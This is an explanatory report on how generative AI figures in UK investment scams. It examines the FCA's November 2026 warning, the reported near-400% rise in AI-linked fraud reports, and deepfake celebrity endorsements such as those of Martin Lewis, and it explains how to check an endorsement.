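# How AI makes investment scams harder to detect: the techniques behind the FCA's November 2026 warning

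## What the FCA warned about and how an investment scam works

On 26 November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms in the UK, issued a press release headed *Check the firm before you invest, FCA warns, as AI scams rise*. It warned about investment scams, which get people to pay into an investment that does not exist or is not what the sellers say it is. Sheree Howard, the FCA's executive director of authorisations, said in the main statement, "AI makes creating online scams easier and harder for people to identify." The trade site Actuarial Post reprinted the statement in *Check the firm before you invest as AI scams rise*. Howard told people to look a firm up on Firm Checker, the FCA's public search tool for authorised firms, before taking up an investment, a pension offer or a loan.

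That sentence contains two separate claims. If AI only makes scams cheaper to produce, people meet more of them, but anyone who knows the usual warning signs can still catch them. If AI makes scams harder to recognise, those signs become less useful. Evidence of cheaper production comes from what criminals put out and what police and journalists find in their files. Testing whether scams are harder to recognise requires showing people real and fake material and counting their mistakes. The figures in the release don't directly measure either. One is a near-400% rise in AI-linked reports, in which victims tell Report Fraud, the police reporting service for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, that AI was, or may have been, involved. The others come from a survey of what UK adults believe they have seen and think they could spot.

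Investment scams were already a large problem before anyone measured AI's role in them. In *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025*, the City of London Police put the year's losses at £879.8 million across 34,673 reports, 31% more reports than the year before. (Official counts usually use the word "fraud", which means the same as "scam" here.) In its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted £221.5 million lost to investment scams in 14,893 cases, a record and 40% more money than in 2024. Its count is narrower because it covers only authorised push payments, the bank transfers that victims make themselves after being deceived, while the police count whatever victims report. Both organisations caution that people can take months or years to find out that an investment was false, so some of the losses counted in 2025 come from scams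 that began well before then.

### What authorisation gives a customer

Almost every firm that sells financial services in the UK needs the FCA's permission. The FCA oversees the conduct of about 35,500 firms, mainly under powers from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. To be authorised, a firm must show the FCA that it meets a range of requirements, and it receives permission only for particular services. The FCA continues to supervise firms after authorising them and can take enforcement action, including criminal prosecution, against those that fail to meet its requirements.

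Authorisation matters most to customers when something goes wrong. The FCA's *Your rights with financial services* (2023) describes two protections. A customer who cannot resolve a complaint with the firm can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and if the firm goes out of business, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme can pay compensation. Neither covers someone who dealt with an unauthorised firm, and the FCA's Warning List page says that person is unlikely to get the money back. Most crypto activity falls outside UK regulation, so even a customer of a properly registered crypto firm may have no access to either scheme.

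Some scammers exploit people's trust in authorised firms by setting up clone firms, which use the name, branding or registration details of a genuine authorised firm. Someone who checks only the name will find it on the register and can still end up paying the scammers.

Banks must also reimburse many victims of authorised push payment fraud under Payment Systems Regulator rules in force since 7 October 2024. The rules cover transfers of up to £85,000 between UK accounts and claims made within 13 months. Victims recovered 48% of their losses to investment scams in 2025, compared with 78% for purchase scams, in which someone pays for goods that never arrive, according to UK Finance, whose figures include payments outside those rules. The difference may be partly due to how the money is sent. Cavaglieri, in *Scam Empire*, written for the consumer organisation Which?, points out that the reimbursement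 rules cover only UK bank transfers, while scammers steer victims towards cryptocurrency and lightly regulated payment apps and coach them on getting past the bank's questions.

### The stages of an online investment scam

The fullest inside view of such a scam comes from 1.9 terabytes of files that an anonymous source leaked to Swedish Television. The files came from two call-centre operations, one in Georgia and one spread over Israel, Bulgaria, Ukraine, Spain and Cyprus. They list 32,934 victims in 33 countries and at least $275 million in payments. A consortium of news organisations published its findings from them in March 2025 as Scam Empire. Reporters contacted 182 of the people listed as investors, and 166 said they had been scammed. *The Milking*, by Qurium, a digital-forensics organisation that worked on the files, follows the process from first contact to last and is the source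 of most of the detail below.

An investment scam starts with an advert or a message. Fraudsters mostly advertise on social media, often with pictures of celebrities, and also reach people who search for investments on Google or Bing, according to the FCA's guide *Crypto investment scams* (2018, last updated February 2026). They also still use cold calls and letters. The online advert leads to a professional-looking page that invites the visitor to register.

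People who register give their contact details, and a salesperson rings within a day, sometimes within minutes. The caller often gives a company name that does not match the page. Many people who had signed up to something like "BitApp24" were confused to hear from "Golden Currencies" or "FX Admirals". These operations can create brands cheaply. In *These 81 investment platforms were part of a scam network*, the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, traced all 81 to a single operation.

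This first caller is friendly and patient, works from a script, and tells anyone who gives their age that they sound much younger. The caller asks about age, job and salary to find out how much money the target has. One agent quickly dropped a target who turned out to be 21. The caller then asks for a utility bill and a passport or driving licence, as a real broker would, and rejects blurry copies. The call ends with a small first payment, usually $250, which about one in fourteen of the people who registered made.

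The personal "adviser" calls the next day. In the leaked files, these "trading experts" are in their twenties, have no apparent trading experience, and may prepare for the call by reading an investment website. A senior colleague on the line tells new recruits what to say, word for word. The adviser asks about family and hobbies, remembers the answers, and may stay in touch for six months or more. Early on, the adviser also persuades the victim to install remote-access software, supposedly to help with a confusing platform. The software lets the adviser see the victim's screen, including their online bank account.

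The operators control the balance that the victim sees on the platform. The FCA describes software that fakes both prices and returns. At the Georgian and Israeli-run centres, a balance might first dip below zero after the victim's "poor decisions", so that the adviser could rescue it. Profits then appear, along with a suggestion to move up from Beginner to Silver, Gold or Platinum, which takes €10,000 or more. The adviser may also offer company credit as a favour, and many victims then lose track of how much of the balance they paid in and how much they supposedly owe.

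UK Finance's members recorded 57,213 payments in those 14,893 investment cases, an average of nearly four per case, compared with one and a half for purchase scams. Starting small also helps the scam get past the bank's checks, because a modest payment looks normal and later ones increase from there. Warnings on the payment screen have little effect at this point because the victim trusts the payee.

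When a victim asks for money back, every explanation the scammers give in the leaked calls ends with a demand for another payment. They cite an unexpected tax, a commission, a blockchain fault or a money-laundering investigation that supposedly only a new deposit can close. If the victim resists, a more aggressive colleague takes over and suggests quick loans, borrowing from friends or selling property. Qurium put withdrawals at 2% of deposits. The South African news site Daily Maverick (2025), working from the same leak, counted $7 million withdrawn against $247 million paid in, about 3%. Because scammers let a few small withdrawals through, receiving one is weak evidence that a platform is genuine.

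Some victims are targeted again through recovery fraud, in which a scammer offers to retrieve their lost money for a fee. Callers from the Georgian operation posed as the Financial Action Task Force (an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering) and as Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority. Others posed as a lawyer and asked for 10% of the recoverable sum in advance. The callers had the victims' details because the call centres trade them.

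### Where generative AI comes in

Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video on request. In principle, it can produce anything in the process above that a person would otherwise have to write, film or record, but most reported cases involve the start of that process.

A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered video, image or sound that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. In investment scams, it replaces the celebrity photograph used in older adverts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Deepfake AI Trading Scams Target Global Investors* describes a campaign, investigated by the security company Group-IB, in which the Dutch politician Geert Wilders seemed to endorse a trading platform on a news broadcast. The usual steps followed: a fabricated news article with false expert interviews and doctored charts, a registration form, and a first deposit of $100 to $250. A City of London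 Police assessment published in September 2026 describes a British victim who invested after seeing a celebrity video on social media, watched apparent profits build up on a platform, paid in more, and only later came across warnings that the video was probably AI-made.

Such cases can be hard to confirm afterwards. A man whose calls are among the Scam Empire recordings said it all began with a video of the television presenter Ben Fogle trading. But OCCRP's *Celebrities Voice Anger And Frustration Over Online Scam Ads That Target Fans* reports that Fogle and his lawyers looked for the footage and never found it.

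A voice clone is AI-generated speech that imitates a particular person's voice. In investment scams, criminals mostly use it alongside the deepfake, as the audio for the false endorsement. They could also use it later, on the telephone. Some victims told the police that criminals had used cloned voices to get through telephone banking security. In that case, however, the voice has to fool the bank, and UK Finance recorded its lowest ever telephone banking losses in 2025.

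Large language models, the generative AI behind chatbots, write and converse in text. Scammers can use them to write adverts, articles and websites, and then to message targets who have handed over their contact details. The City of London Police list chatbots among the things victims have reported. Which? warned in June 2026 that AI removes the spelling mistakes and poor grammar that used to give fraudsters away. It is plausible that this makes scams harder to recognise, but Which? offers the warning as advice and cites no test of whether readers now miss more scams.

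The leak suggests that people still handled the "adviser" stage. The Georgian operation employed around 85 people in April 2024 and the other at least 480 in August 2023. Qurium found only limited use of AI there. Advisers sent victims fake passports to win their trust, and some of the passport photographs came from AI tools. The files date from 2024 and earlier, so they don't show how such a call centre works now.

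The scheme is older than any of these tools. OCCRP's *Trail of Broken Lives Leads to Kyiv Call Center* (2020) called a similar business an old-fashioned boiler room (an office of high-pressure telephone salesmen) with social media added. OCCRP's *Down the Bitcoin Funnel* describes fake celebrity news, clips of famous people praising Bitcoin, a $250 deposit and a handover to a trader, none of which required a deepfake.

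The National Assessment Centre (2026), the part of the National Crime Agency that assesses serious and organised crime, reached a similar view in its assessment of fraud, published on 9 March 2026 to inform the government's new Fraud Strategy. It judged that criminals currently use generative AI to enhance existing frauds, not to create entirely new ones. According to the assessment, criminals defrauding large businesses have made deepfakes for one particular target, as in the video meeting with fake colleagues that led a finance worker to transfer £20 million. In investment fraud against individuals, they use generative AI to produce videos and websites that will engage as many people as possible.

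That judgement is more direct evidence that AI makes scams cheaper to produce than that it makes them harder to recognise. The Centre does mention growing "sophistication", but it describes criminals using AI in investment fraud to reach more people. It says they probably need to do this to keep their profits up as prevention and public awareness improve. Staffing limits what they can gain from reach alone. If one registration in fourteen ends in a deposit, doubling registrations should roughly double the number of depositors, each of whom then needs an adviser on the telephone for months. Cheap video doesn't reduce the advisers' wage bill, but chatbots might.

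The Centre's assessment draws on unpublished intelligence and on open sources from 2025 or earlier, so "currently" in the assessment means the recent past. In their foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin expect the next jump to come from agentic AI, systems that carry out a chain of tasks on their own. Both companies sell fraud detection to banks, and they give no figures to support this prediction.

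## What the near-400% rise counts

Reports of investment fraud mentioning suspected AI rose 395%, from 193 in 2024/25 to 956 in 2025/26, according to the FCA release that Actuarial Post reprinted. These are financial years, so the later one ran from April 2025 to March 2026. The City of London Police, who run Report Fraud, had published the same two numbers on 3 September 2026, when they announced the service's first annual assessment.

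The near-400% rise is in reports in which victims suspected AI. Nobody has counted AI investment scams themselves, although Investment Week's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026), published on the morning of the release, presented the figure as a rise in scams. The number of reports goes up if criminals use AI more or if more victims think of AI when they describe what happened.

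### Investment fraud or all fraud?

The FCA describes the 956 reports as reports of investment fraud. The City of London Police describe them more broadly, as reports "where victims identified AI as a factor", and say investment fraud made up the largest proportion, so some of the reports must have concerned other kinds of fraud. For example, some victims suspected cloned voices in telephone banking.

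The police description is more likely to be right, because the police hold the data. The FCA might have asked them for a separate count of investment cases, but that is very unlikely to have produced exactly the same two numbers. The police announcement doesn't break the figures down by type of fraud, so the point is unsettled. The full assessment, which Report Fraud offers as a download, may include a breakdown.

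The difference could be large, because "largest proportion" would fit either 300 or 600 investment cases out of 956. If the police are right, 395% is the rise in AI-linked reports of every kind, and the rise for investment fraud alone could be higher or lower.

### What the victims lost

The police also published the losses in AI-linked reports. Dividing them by the number of reports gives the averages in the last row.

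| AI-linked reports | 2024/25 | 2025/26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | 193 | 956 | +395% |
| Reported losses | £1.2 million | £9.6 million | +700% |
| Average loss per report | about £6,200 | about £10,000 | about +60% |

Losses rose eightfold because there were five times as many reports and each involved more money on average. The change in the average may be unreliable because the earlier year had so few reports. A single £300,000 loss would account for a quarter of that year's total.

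The FCA's release also gives an average loss of £28,188, directly after the AI figures. This covers all investment fraud victims in 2025/26, whether or not they mentioned AI. The average AI-linked report involved just over a third of that amount. The £28,188 is easy to mistake for the typical loss in an AI scam, and Investment Week put "Fraud victims lose £28k on average" under its headline about AI.

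At £28,188 each, £9.6 million would account for only about 340 of the 956 reports. So either many of the reports concern other kinds of fraud with smaller losses, or investment victims who mention AI lose less than other investment victims. The second explanation is plausible too, because someone who realises after a first payment of $250 that the celebrity video was fake will probably report only a small loss, while someone who trusts the "adviser" for six months may lose a pension. The published totals aren't detailed enough to tell which explanation is right.

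### The share of all investment fraud

Despite the fivefold rise, AI-linked reports made up at most a small share of reported investment fraud. City of London Police totals for calendar 2025 show 34,673 investment fraud reports and £879.8 million lost. Even if all 956 AI-linked reports concerned investments, they would account for about 2.8% of those reports and 1.1% of the losses.

The AI figures run to March 2026, but the totals stop in December 2025. This mismatch makes little difference. Even if the financial-year total were a fifth lower than the calendar-year total, the AI-linked share of reports would still be under 3.5%.

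Investment fraud reports as a whole rose 31% in 2025. If AI-linked reports had grown at the same rate, they would have risen from 193 to about 253. General growth in investment fraud therefore explains roughly 60 of the 763 extra reports, and something else must explain the other 700 or so.

AI-linked reports also don't explain much of the overall growth in investment fraud reports. Victims made about 8,200 more investment fraud reports in 2025 than in 2024, and the 763 extra AI-linked reports equal about 9% of that increase. Criminals may have used AI in many of the other cases without victims mentioning it in their reports.

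### What pushes the count up or down

The count misses victims who never reported the scam and those who never noticed the AI. A target may spot a strange mouth movement in a video, but has little reason to wonder whether AI wrote a fluent message. According to the FBI's 2025 report, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, investment scammers often use AI to produce thousands of conversations "that appear different to each prospective victim". Each person sees only one of those conversations, so AI-written text is probably much rarer in victims' reports than in the scams themselves.

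Other victims suspect AI where there was none. Scammers can edit genuine footage or put a false caption on it, and a victim who later reads about deepfakes may assume the clip was one. The untraced Ben Fogle video could be such a case. Some scams also claim to trade with AI, so a victim who mentions AI might only be repeating the sales pitch. Neither the FCA's release nor the police announcement explains whether the count excludes such reports.

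If these errors stayed the same from year to year, they would distort the number of reports but not the growth rate. A count that includes one case in ten every year grows at the same rate as the total. But public awareness of AI fakes has probably changed, and the growth rate is very sensitive to that change because the starting number is small.

The rise from 193 to 956 AI-linked reports could mean that criminals used AI in a larger share of investment frauds, or that victims mentioned it more often. Either of two hypothetical cases would produce these counts, assuming every AI-linked report concerned an investment. In the first, criminals used AI in 20% of reported investment frauds in both years, but the share of affected victims who mentioned it rose from one in 27 to one in seven. In the second, one in seven affected victims mentioned AI in both years, but its share of reported investment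 frauds rose from about 5% to 20%.

Some evidence suggests that awareness affects reporting. According to FStech's *Romance fraud victims lost over £102m last year*, police attributed part of a 29% rise in romance fraud reports in 2025 to victims' growing awareness and confidence to report. The same could be true of investment fraud. Awareness seems even more likely to affect whether someone already filling in a report thinks to mention AI.

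The reporting service also changed in December 2025, when Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud, so the later year combines about eight months of the old service with four of the new one. In a conference presentation, Report Fraud (2026) described itself as a new service and not a rebrand. If its form prompts people to mention AI, or its staff label reports differently, the count could jump without any change in crime. Neither the police announcement nor the FCA's release explains how reports are labelled as AI-linked. Monthly figures would help, because a change of form should show up as a sudden step in December.

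Because victims discover fraud after a delay, some of the increase in AI-linked reports may also reflect what scammers were doing a year or more earlier. Investment fraud reports peaked in July and September 2025, when many people review their investments.

The increase doesn't show that criminals are making frauds harder for victims to identify, although the police announcement presents it that way. Everyone in the count came to suspect AI, even if only after paying. A victim who still believes the celebrity endorsement was real isn't included. If fakes became harder to recognise and nothing else changed, the number of AI-linked reports would fall.

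### What the banks recorded

Bank records offer a partial check because they don't depend on the police form. UK Finance recorded £221.5 million in investment scam losses for 2025, a 40% rise. Cases rose 26%, according to Financial Planning Today's *Crooks steal £1.3bn through payment fraud*, which uses the same data. The average loss per case therefore rose by about 11%, to roughly £14,900. Investment scams made up 6% of authorised push payment cases but 38% of the money lost.

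The police total is about four times as large as UK Finance's by value and more than twice as large by number. Most of the reasons are differences in how the two organisations count. UK Finance covers only bank transfers, and it leaves out failed attempts and losses that victims never mentioned to the bank. Its total includes money that banks later recovered, so recoveries don't explain why it is lower.

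Two other differences probably narrow the gap between the two case counts. UK Finance counts accounts, so one person who pays scammers from two accounts adds two cases. Its figures also cover the whole UK, while Scottish victims report to Police Scotland, not to Report Fraud.

The police figures rely on the losses victims report. One report can include payments from several banks over several years, which may partly explain why the police average of £25,612 a person is so much higher than the average loss per bank case. Some victims may also include profits that existed only on the scammers' platform, though the police don't say how often this happens.

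Despite these differences, the two counts grew at similar rates in 2025, police reports by 31% and bank cases by 26%. The new reporting service can't explain much of either rise, because it opened only in the last month of that year and the banks have their own records. Investment fraud very probably increased, although the reimbursement rules from October 2024 gave victims a stronger reason to tell their bank, which may have added some cases to the 2025 figures.

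Other evidence points to growth. The National Assessment Centre judged it likely that the fraud threat to people and businesses in the UK increased between 2023 and 2025. BioCatch, a fraud-detection company, measured 62% more scam attempts in 2025 at nine UK financial institutions, though that figure covers many kinds of scam. These figures support a substantial rise in investment fraud, but they can't confirm a fivefold rise in the AI-made part of it because none of them separates scams that used AI from scams that didn't.

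### The FBI's count

The FBI publishes a similar count for the United States, with a higher share for AI. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center, where Americans report online crime, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. Investment fraud accounted for 72,984 of the complaints and $8.65 billion of the losses, according to Security Point Break's *Fraud, Not Hacking, Drove 2025 Cyber Losses* (2026).

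In the same report, the FBI linked 22,364 complaints to AI, about 2.2% of the total, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the $893 million lost. That was about 7.3% of all US investment fraud losses. The comparable UK figure is at most 1.1%.

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-linked only if the person complaining mentions AI, so its count, like the British one, misses scams in which the victim doesn't suspect AI. The sevenfold gap between the two countries therefore doesn't show that American scammers use AI seven times as much. It could come from differences in the complaint forms, from how much each public has heard about deepfakes, or from a few very large American losses. The gap does show how unstable a share can be when it depends on victims' suspicions.

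The American figures also bear on the disagreement between the FCA and the police. The FBI's AI count includes crimes other than investment fraud, such as fake job applicants and calls that imitate a relative in distress. AI-linked complaints involved about $40,000 on average, about a third of the average for investment fraud complaints, which was about $118,000. The proportion is almost the same in the UK, as one would expect if the 956 British reports also covered several kinds of fraud. But the similarity could be a coincidence, and a breakdown from the police would be much better evidence.

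### Separating more scams from more harmful ones

Researchers who monitor AI incidents face the same problem with their counts. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count mixes people's readiness to report, the scale on which people use or meet the AI system ("exposure"), and how often it harms those it reaches. They propose estimating total harm and exposure separately for two periods, then comparing how fast each has grown.

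For investment scams, this separates the two claims in the FCA's warning. Cheaper production raises exposure, because more people see scams. Scams that are harder to recognise should raise harm per exposure, because a larger share of those people pay. Suppose five times as many people lost money to AI-made investment adverts while ten times as many saw them. Someone who saw an advert would then be half as likely to lose money, even though the number of victims had risen by 400%.

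Mengesha and colleagues name four possible results. Harm is "escalating" when exposure and harm per exposure both rise, and "mitigating" when exposure rises but harm per exposure falls. When exposure falls, harm is "concentrating" if the people still exposed fare worse and "receding" if they don't. If the data can't establish one of the trends, the researchers call the question unclassifiable.

Their own test case shows how badly a raw count can mislead. They searched a public database built from news reports for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two cases in 2024. For 2025 they found twelve entries, but some of these summarised wider findings, so the twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. One of the summaries was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A count like that can rise by thousands because a company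 publishes a number, whether or not the harm itself has increased.

AI investment scams can't be classified on the British evidence. The 956 reports are a weak measure of harm. Mengesha and colleagues treat the cases in a database as a minimum for the true number, but some of the 956 victims may be wrong that AI was used, so that minimum is uncertain. Comparing trends avoids a bias only if the bias stays constant, and both public awareness and the reporting service changed between these two years.

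Exposure is even harder to measure. The FCA found that 33% of UK adults believed they had seen an investment promotion in the past year that used AI. Mengesha and colleagues suggest using surveys like this to estimate exposure, by multiplying the share of people exposed to a scam by the size of the population. But the FCA's figure covers a single year, so it can't show a trend, and it records only what people believed they saw. Asking the same question every year would show whether exposure is changing. Checking a random sample of fraud reports against the original adverts and messages, where victims still have them, would show how often victims miss AI or suspect it wrongly.

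## Judging adverts and videos that show well-known people

Victims who mention AI to the police commonly describe a video in which a trusted public figure seems to endorse an investment, according to the City of London Police. Cavaglieri (2025) reports in *How crypto investment scammers peddle celebrity deepfakes online with ease* that celebrity deepfakes were also the scam adverts people reported most often to the UK's Advertising Standards Authority in 2024. Some of these videos alter real footage and others show scenes that never happened, so a viewer might notice different mistakes in each kind.

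### What a fake endorsement looks like

To make an altered clip, scammers take genuine footage and change the mouth to fit new words, or replace the speaker's face. The studio, clothes and gestures are still real, so any mistakes tend to be around the mouth or at the edges of the face. Ramsey's *Social media deepfakes promote sham Quantum AI investment scheme* describes an advert from early 2026 for Quantum AI, a sham trading platform. In it, the influencer Andrew Tate appears to tell a podcast host that an automatic AI trading tool first made him a millionaire. Ramsey traced the pictures to genuine clips of Tate that someone had manipulated.

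The account that posted the Tate advert also posted videos that seemed to be entirely AI-generated, about someone who had made $80,000 in a week. A video like this has no original to find, and mistakes can appear anywhere in it. Hair or skin may look odd, the lighting may be wrong, or an object may vanish partway through. Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *What I See is What I Hear*, point out that altering a recording can leave a mismatch between the changed and unchanged parts, which a wholly generated clip doesn't have. A wholly generated video may therefore have fewer flaws to find than an altered one.

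Scammers can also play a cloned voice over real footage or photographs. Nothing looks wrong unless the speaker's lips are visible and don't fit the words. When Pasternak and colleagues showed people clips in which only the sound was fake, hearing participants recognised 90% of them as fake, but deaf participants without cochlear implants recognised only 41%. Someone who watches an advert on mute and reads the captions probably isn't much better at detecting this kind of fake than the deaf participants were.

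The oldest kind of fake is a still picture with an invented quotation. Nordea, a Nordic bank, describes adverts that imitate a well-known newspaper, with a headline claiming that a celebrity's latest investment has baffled experts and made the banks tremble. The advert links to a full article in the same style. The photograph may be genuine, so readers can't tell by examining it whether the celebrity said the words beside it.

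Many adverts combine several of these. In July 2025 Cavaglieri found adverts for a fake BBC story within minutes of going on Facebook. The story contained a transcript and a video of a supposed interview on *This Morning*, ITV's daytime programme, in which the consumer finance expert Martin Lewis recommended something called "Ashvale Cryptics".

### Why a familiar face works

An unknown trading platform has no reputation, so scammers borrow somebody else's. AAP's *Scammers use AI in 'deepfake' investment scam* notes that some people have called Lewis "the most trusted man in Britain", which makes him an obvious choice. A viewer who has followed his advice on bills or savings for years may feel that Lewis has already checked the platform.

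A familiar programme also makes the advert more convincing by making it look like news. Viewers don't expect a presenter on the BBC or ITV to be selling them something, and they may assume the broadcaster has checked what its guests say.

A case that Cavaglieri reports shows both effects. In February 2025, Karen (not her real name), a 61-year-old former police officer from Belfast, saw a Facebook advert that showed the prime minister, Keir Starmer, discussing investment bonds with the broadcaster Piers Morgan. Later that day she saw another video of Lewis appearing to promote the same bonds. She took them for news stories and entered her contact details. The usual calls and demands for payment followed, and she lost £2,350. Her bank eventually covered the loss after Which? took up the case. The Lewis video must have seemed to confirm the first one, but the same people could easily have made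 both.

Online advertising also lets scammers choose who sees the video. According to OCCRP, marketers collect the details of people who respond and pass them to the scammers, who pay for each person who makes a deposit. This gives the marketers a reason to look for likely investors, not just large audiences. Ynetnews' *AI-powered scam Hits Israeli investors, deepfakes and fake stocks fuel major losses* describes how scammers in Israel made different versions of their celebrity videos for different groups, some with Russian subtitles, and released them to coincide with news events.

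The adverts are cheap to run. The research firm Fenimore Harper found that in a single month advertisers spent £21,000 on more than 250 fake adverts about Starmer on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram. Cavaglieri, who cites the research, says they reached up to 891,834 people. That is about 2.4p a person, so one first deposit of £200 would pay for showing the adverts to roughly 8,500 people. A campaign can therefore make money even if nearly everyone recognises the fake, so a scam with a clumsy video may still be profitable.

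It is harder to say whether adverts persuade people better than other approaches do. Of the 203 people who reported investment scams to Which? between January and mid-October 2025, nearly half had come across them online or through social media, and 56% of that group lost money. At most a fifth of those targeted by telephone did. The difference could come entirely from which scams people report, because someone who scrolls past a fake advert has little reason to report it, whereas an unwanted call is annoying enough to report even when it fails.

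### Fake endorsements by Martin Lewis since 2017

Scammers were using Lewis's name long before they could imitate his voice. Lewis says the fake adverts spread widely in 2017. *Martin Lewis settles lawsuit as Facebook agrees to donate £3m* (Mason, 2019) reports that more than 1,000 adverts misusing his name or picture appeared on Facebook within a year. Lewis sued the company for defamation in April 2018. He dropped the case in January 2019, when Facebook agreed to give £3 million to a new Citizens Advice project against scams and to build a tool for reporting scam adverts in the UK.

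Lewis has never advertised investments, but those early adverts fooled some of his friends. They sometimes contacted him to say they had just put money into the scheme he was supposedly advertising, he said in BBC News' *Martin Lewis felt 'sick' seeing deepfake scam ad on Facebook*.

The first reported deepfake of Lewis appeared in July 2023. *WARNING* (Shaw and Lekarski, 2023) describes a Facebook video in which he seemed to sit in his office and recommend Quantum AI as a new Elon Musk project, above a caption resembling the branding of *This Morning*. Lewis said it was the first deepfake scam advert he knew of, featuring him or anyone else. He didn't think it was perfect, and a television presenter who interviewed him about it noticed some glitching, but added that this often happens on video calls.

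Lewis predicted in the same interview that within a year or two scammers would fake a whole conversation, with presenters asking questions and him answering. The "Ashvale Cryptics" interview appeared almost exactly two years later. According to Ramsey, someone alerted Lewis in early 2026 to a Quantum AI video that showed a man attacking his wife, the broadcaster Lara Lewington. The man had supposedly failed to get into the scheme. This video advertised the scheme with a shocking invented event, while the 2023 video had used a recommendation.

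Lewis was already the scammers' favourite celebrity before the first deepfake video of him. Adverts using his name or face were the celebrity scam adverts people reported most to Action Fraud in 2022, the year before that video, and again in 2023, according to Which?'s *The celebrity ad scams you're most likely to see*. Scams using his name took more than £20 million in two years, according to an estimate from his own website, MoneySavingExpert, cited in MoneyWeek's *Millions lost in celebrity ad scams impersonating Elon Musk, Taylor Swift*. Surrey PCC's *Question EVERYTHING* shows that he was still first on Action Fraud's list of impersonated people in November 2025, ahead of Musk and Richard Branson.

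In the FCA's 2026 survey, people who thought they had seen a fake promotion featuring someone well known also named Lewis most often, according to the release that Actuarial Post reprinted. Like the police count, though, the survey misses fakes that nobody noticed. Lewis has said publicly for years that he never does adverts, and anyone who remembers this can dismiss an advert that shows him, however good the video is. Viewers have no such rule for most other celebrities, so fakes of them are more likely to go unnoticed. Lewis's lead in the survey may therefore overstate his share of the fakes in circulation.

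### Fake share tips in Sweden and elsewhere

Scammers also impersonate people who are well known only to investors. In autumn 2025 Swedish media reported on fakes of the financial journalist Gabriel Mellqvist and the investor Günter Mårder. At least 5,000 small savers had lost a total of half a billion kronor that year (about $52.5 million, or roughly $10,500 each), according to Sveriges Radio's *Thousands of small savers in Sweden conned out of millions* (2025). Omni's *Savers are being deceived* (2025) attributes the figures to Sweden's financial regulator.

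The reports differ on what the fakes were. Sveriges Radio's English report describes deepfake adverts, but its Swedish one, *Small savers defrauded out of half a billion* (2025), mentions only fake profiles, and Omni calls the profiles AI-generated. A fake profile could be a copied photograph with some posts underneath. AI Incident Database collects these reports under a cautious title, *Purportedly AI-Generated Deepfake Investment Ads Defrauded 5,000 Swedish Investors*. The half a billion kronor is therefore the loss from scams in which criminals used AI for impersonation, and nobody has published how much of it followed from a video.

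The regulator later collected figures from about 200 financial institutions and found that Swedish consumers lost nearly 1.5 billion kronor to investment fraud of all kinds in 2025 (Karlgren, 2026, *Investeringsbedrägerier*). If that total is comparable with the figure for these share scams, the scams made up about a third of it.

The Swedish scams were "pump and dump" schemes, which work differently from the fake platforms behind most celebrity adverts. The scammers promote a little-known share or cryptocurrency until its price rises and then sell their own holdings, so the price collapses and other buyers lose money, as Bank of Scotland's *Investment scams* explains. The famous person's recommendation is false, but the share and its price rise can be real. In the Israeli case, according to early reports, the scammers' price graph was a genuine screenshot from Google. A cautious person who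 looked up the share would have found that it existed and was going up, and could have bought it through an honest broker.

New Zealand's financial regulator, the FMA, described a similar scheme in *Pump and dump scam nets Kiwi investors* (2025). The scheme's adverts impersonated a business leader and invited people to join a fake investors' chat group.

Loss figures for other celebrity scams don't isolate the effect of video either. According to commonspace.eu, the Georgian call centre in the Scam Empire leak took $35 million, about a third of it from people in the UK, and advertised with both deepfake videos and invented news reports about Lewis, Ben Fogle and the radio presenter Zoe Ball. The largest individual loss in Cavaglieri's article, more than £162,000, began with a fake BBC article that the victim saw on Yahoo, and his account doesn't mention a video.

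### Visual and audio signs

Ramsey lists the usual signs of a deepfake:

- lips slightly out of time with the words
- strange hair, lighting or skin tone
- details that disappear as the video plays
- unnatural blinking, expressions or body movements
- a robotic voice or odd background noise.

These signs are worth knowing because scammers still publish bad fakes. But finding no signs is very weak evidence that a video is real. Age UK's *AI scams* warns that some deepfakes still contain mistakes but the best look perfect, and advises people not to rely on spotting them. The European's *Deepfake celebrity ads drive new wave of investment scams* reports that the Advertising Standards Authority issued ten alerts about deepfake investment adverts in 2025 and says AI-generated media is becoming harder to detect. In a test by Which?, 70% of 514 adults misjudged at least one of the three clips they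 watched.

Fakes are hard to spot partly because the software has improved, but also because scammers can make several versions of a clip and publish the most convincing one. Small phone screens and social media platforms' video compression hide fine detail in both real and fake clips. Some signs also apply to only one kind of fake. Viewers can't check lip movements when a cloned voice speaks over photographs, or listen for a robotic voice in a fake newspaper page.

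Every sign on the list can also have an innocent cause. Real broadcasts drift out of sync, and real people blink oddly under studio lights. Pasternak and colleagues cite research suggesting that warnings about manipulated video can make people more likely to call genuine clips fake without making them better at spotting fakes. That mistake is serious when the clip is news, but it does little harm when the clip is an investment advert, because someone who wrongly rejects a real endorsement has missed only an advert.

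Age UK tells people that if a famous face is selling them an investment online, it is fake. The rule is reasonable but a little too strong, since some celebrities really have been paid to promote cryptocurrency. Even then, a paid endorsement is no evidence that an investment is sound, so a sensible investor would give the video no weight whether or not it is genuine.

### Checking the endorsement instead of the picture

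Someone who still wants to know whether an endorsement is real can check things that don't depend on the quality of the video, such as whether the broadcast took place. Lipson reports in *Investment scams surge* that a fake clip of Nigel Farage on the BBC's *Question Time* deceived a retired woman from Yorkshire, though he had not been on the programme for more than a year. If a prime minister or a famous financial expert had recommended an investment on national television, other news organisations would very probably have covered it.

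A viewer checking an advert needs to find the recommendation itself in the broadcaster's own recording, not just evidence that the person was on the programme. Lewis regularly appears on *This Morning*, so a search may turn up a real interview with the same sofa and shirt, which scammers may have altered to make the advert. The search also has to start from a fresh browser window or the broadcaster's app, because the advert's link may lead to a fake article that "confirms" the interview.

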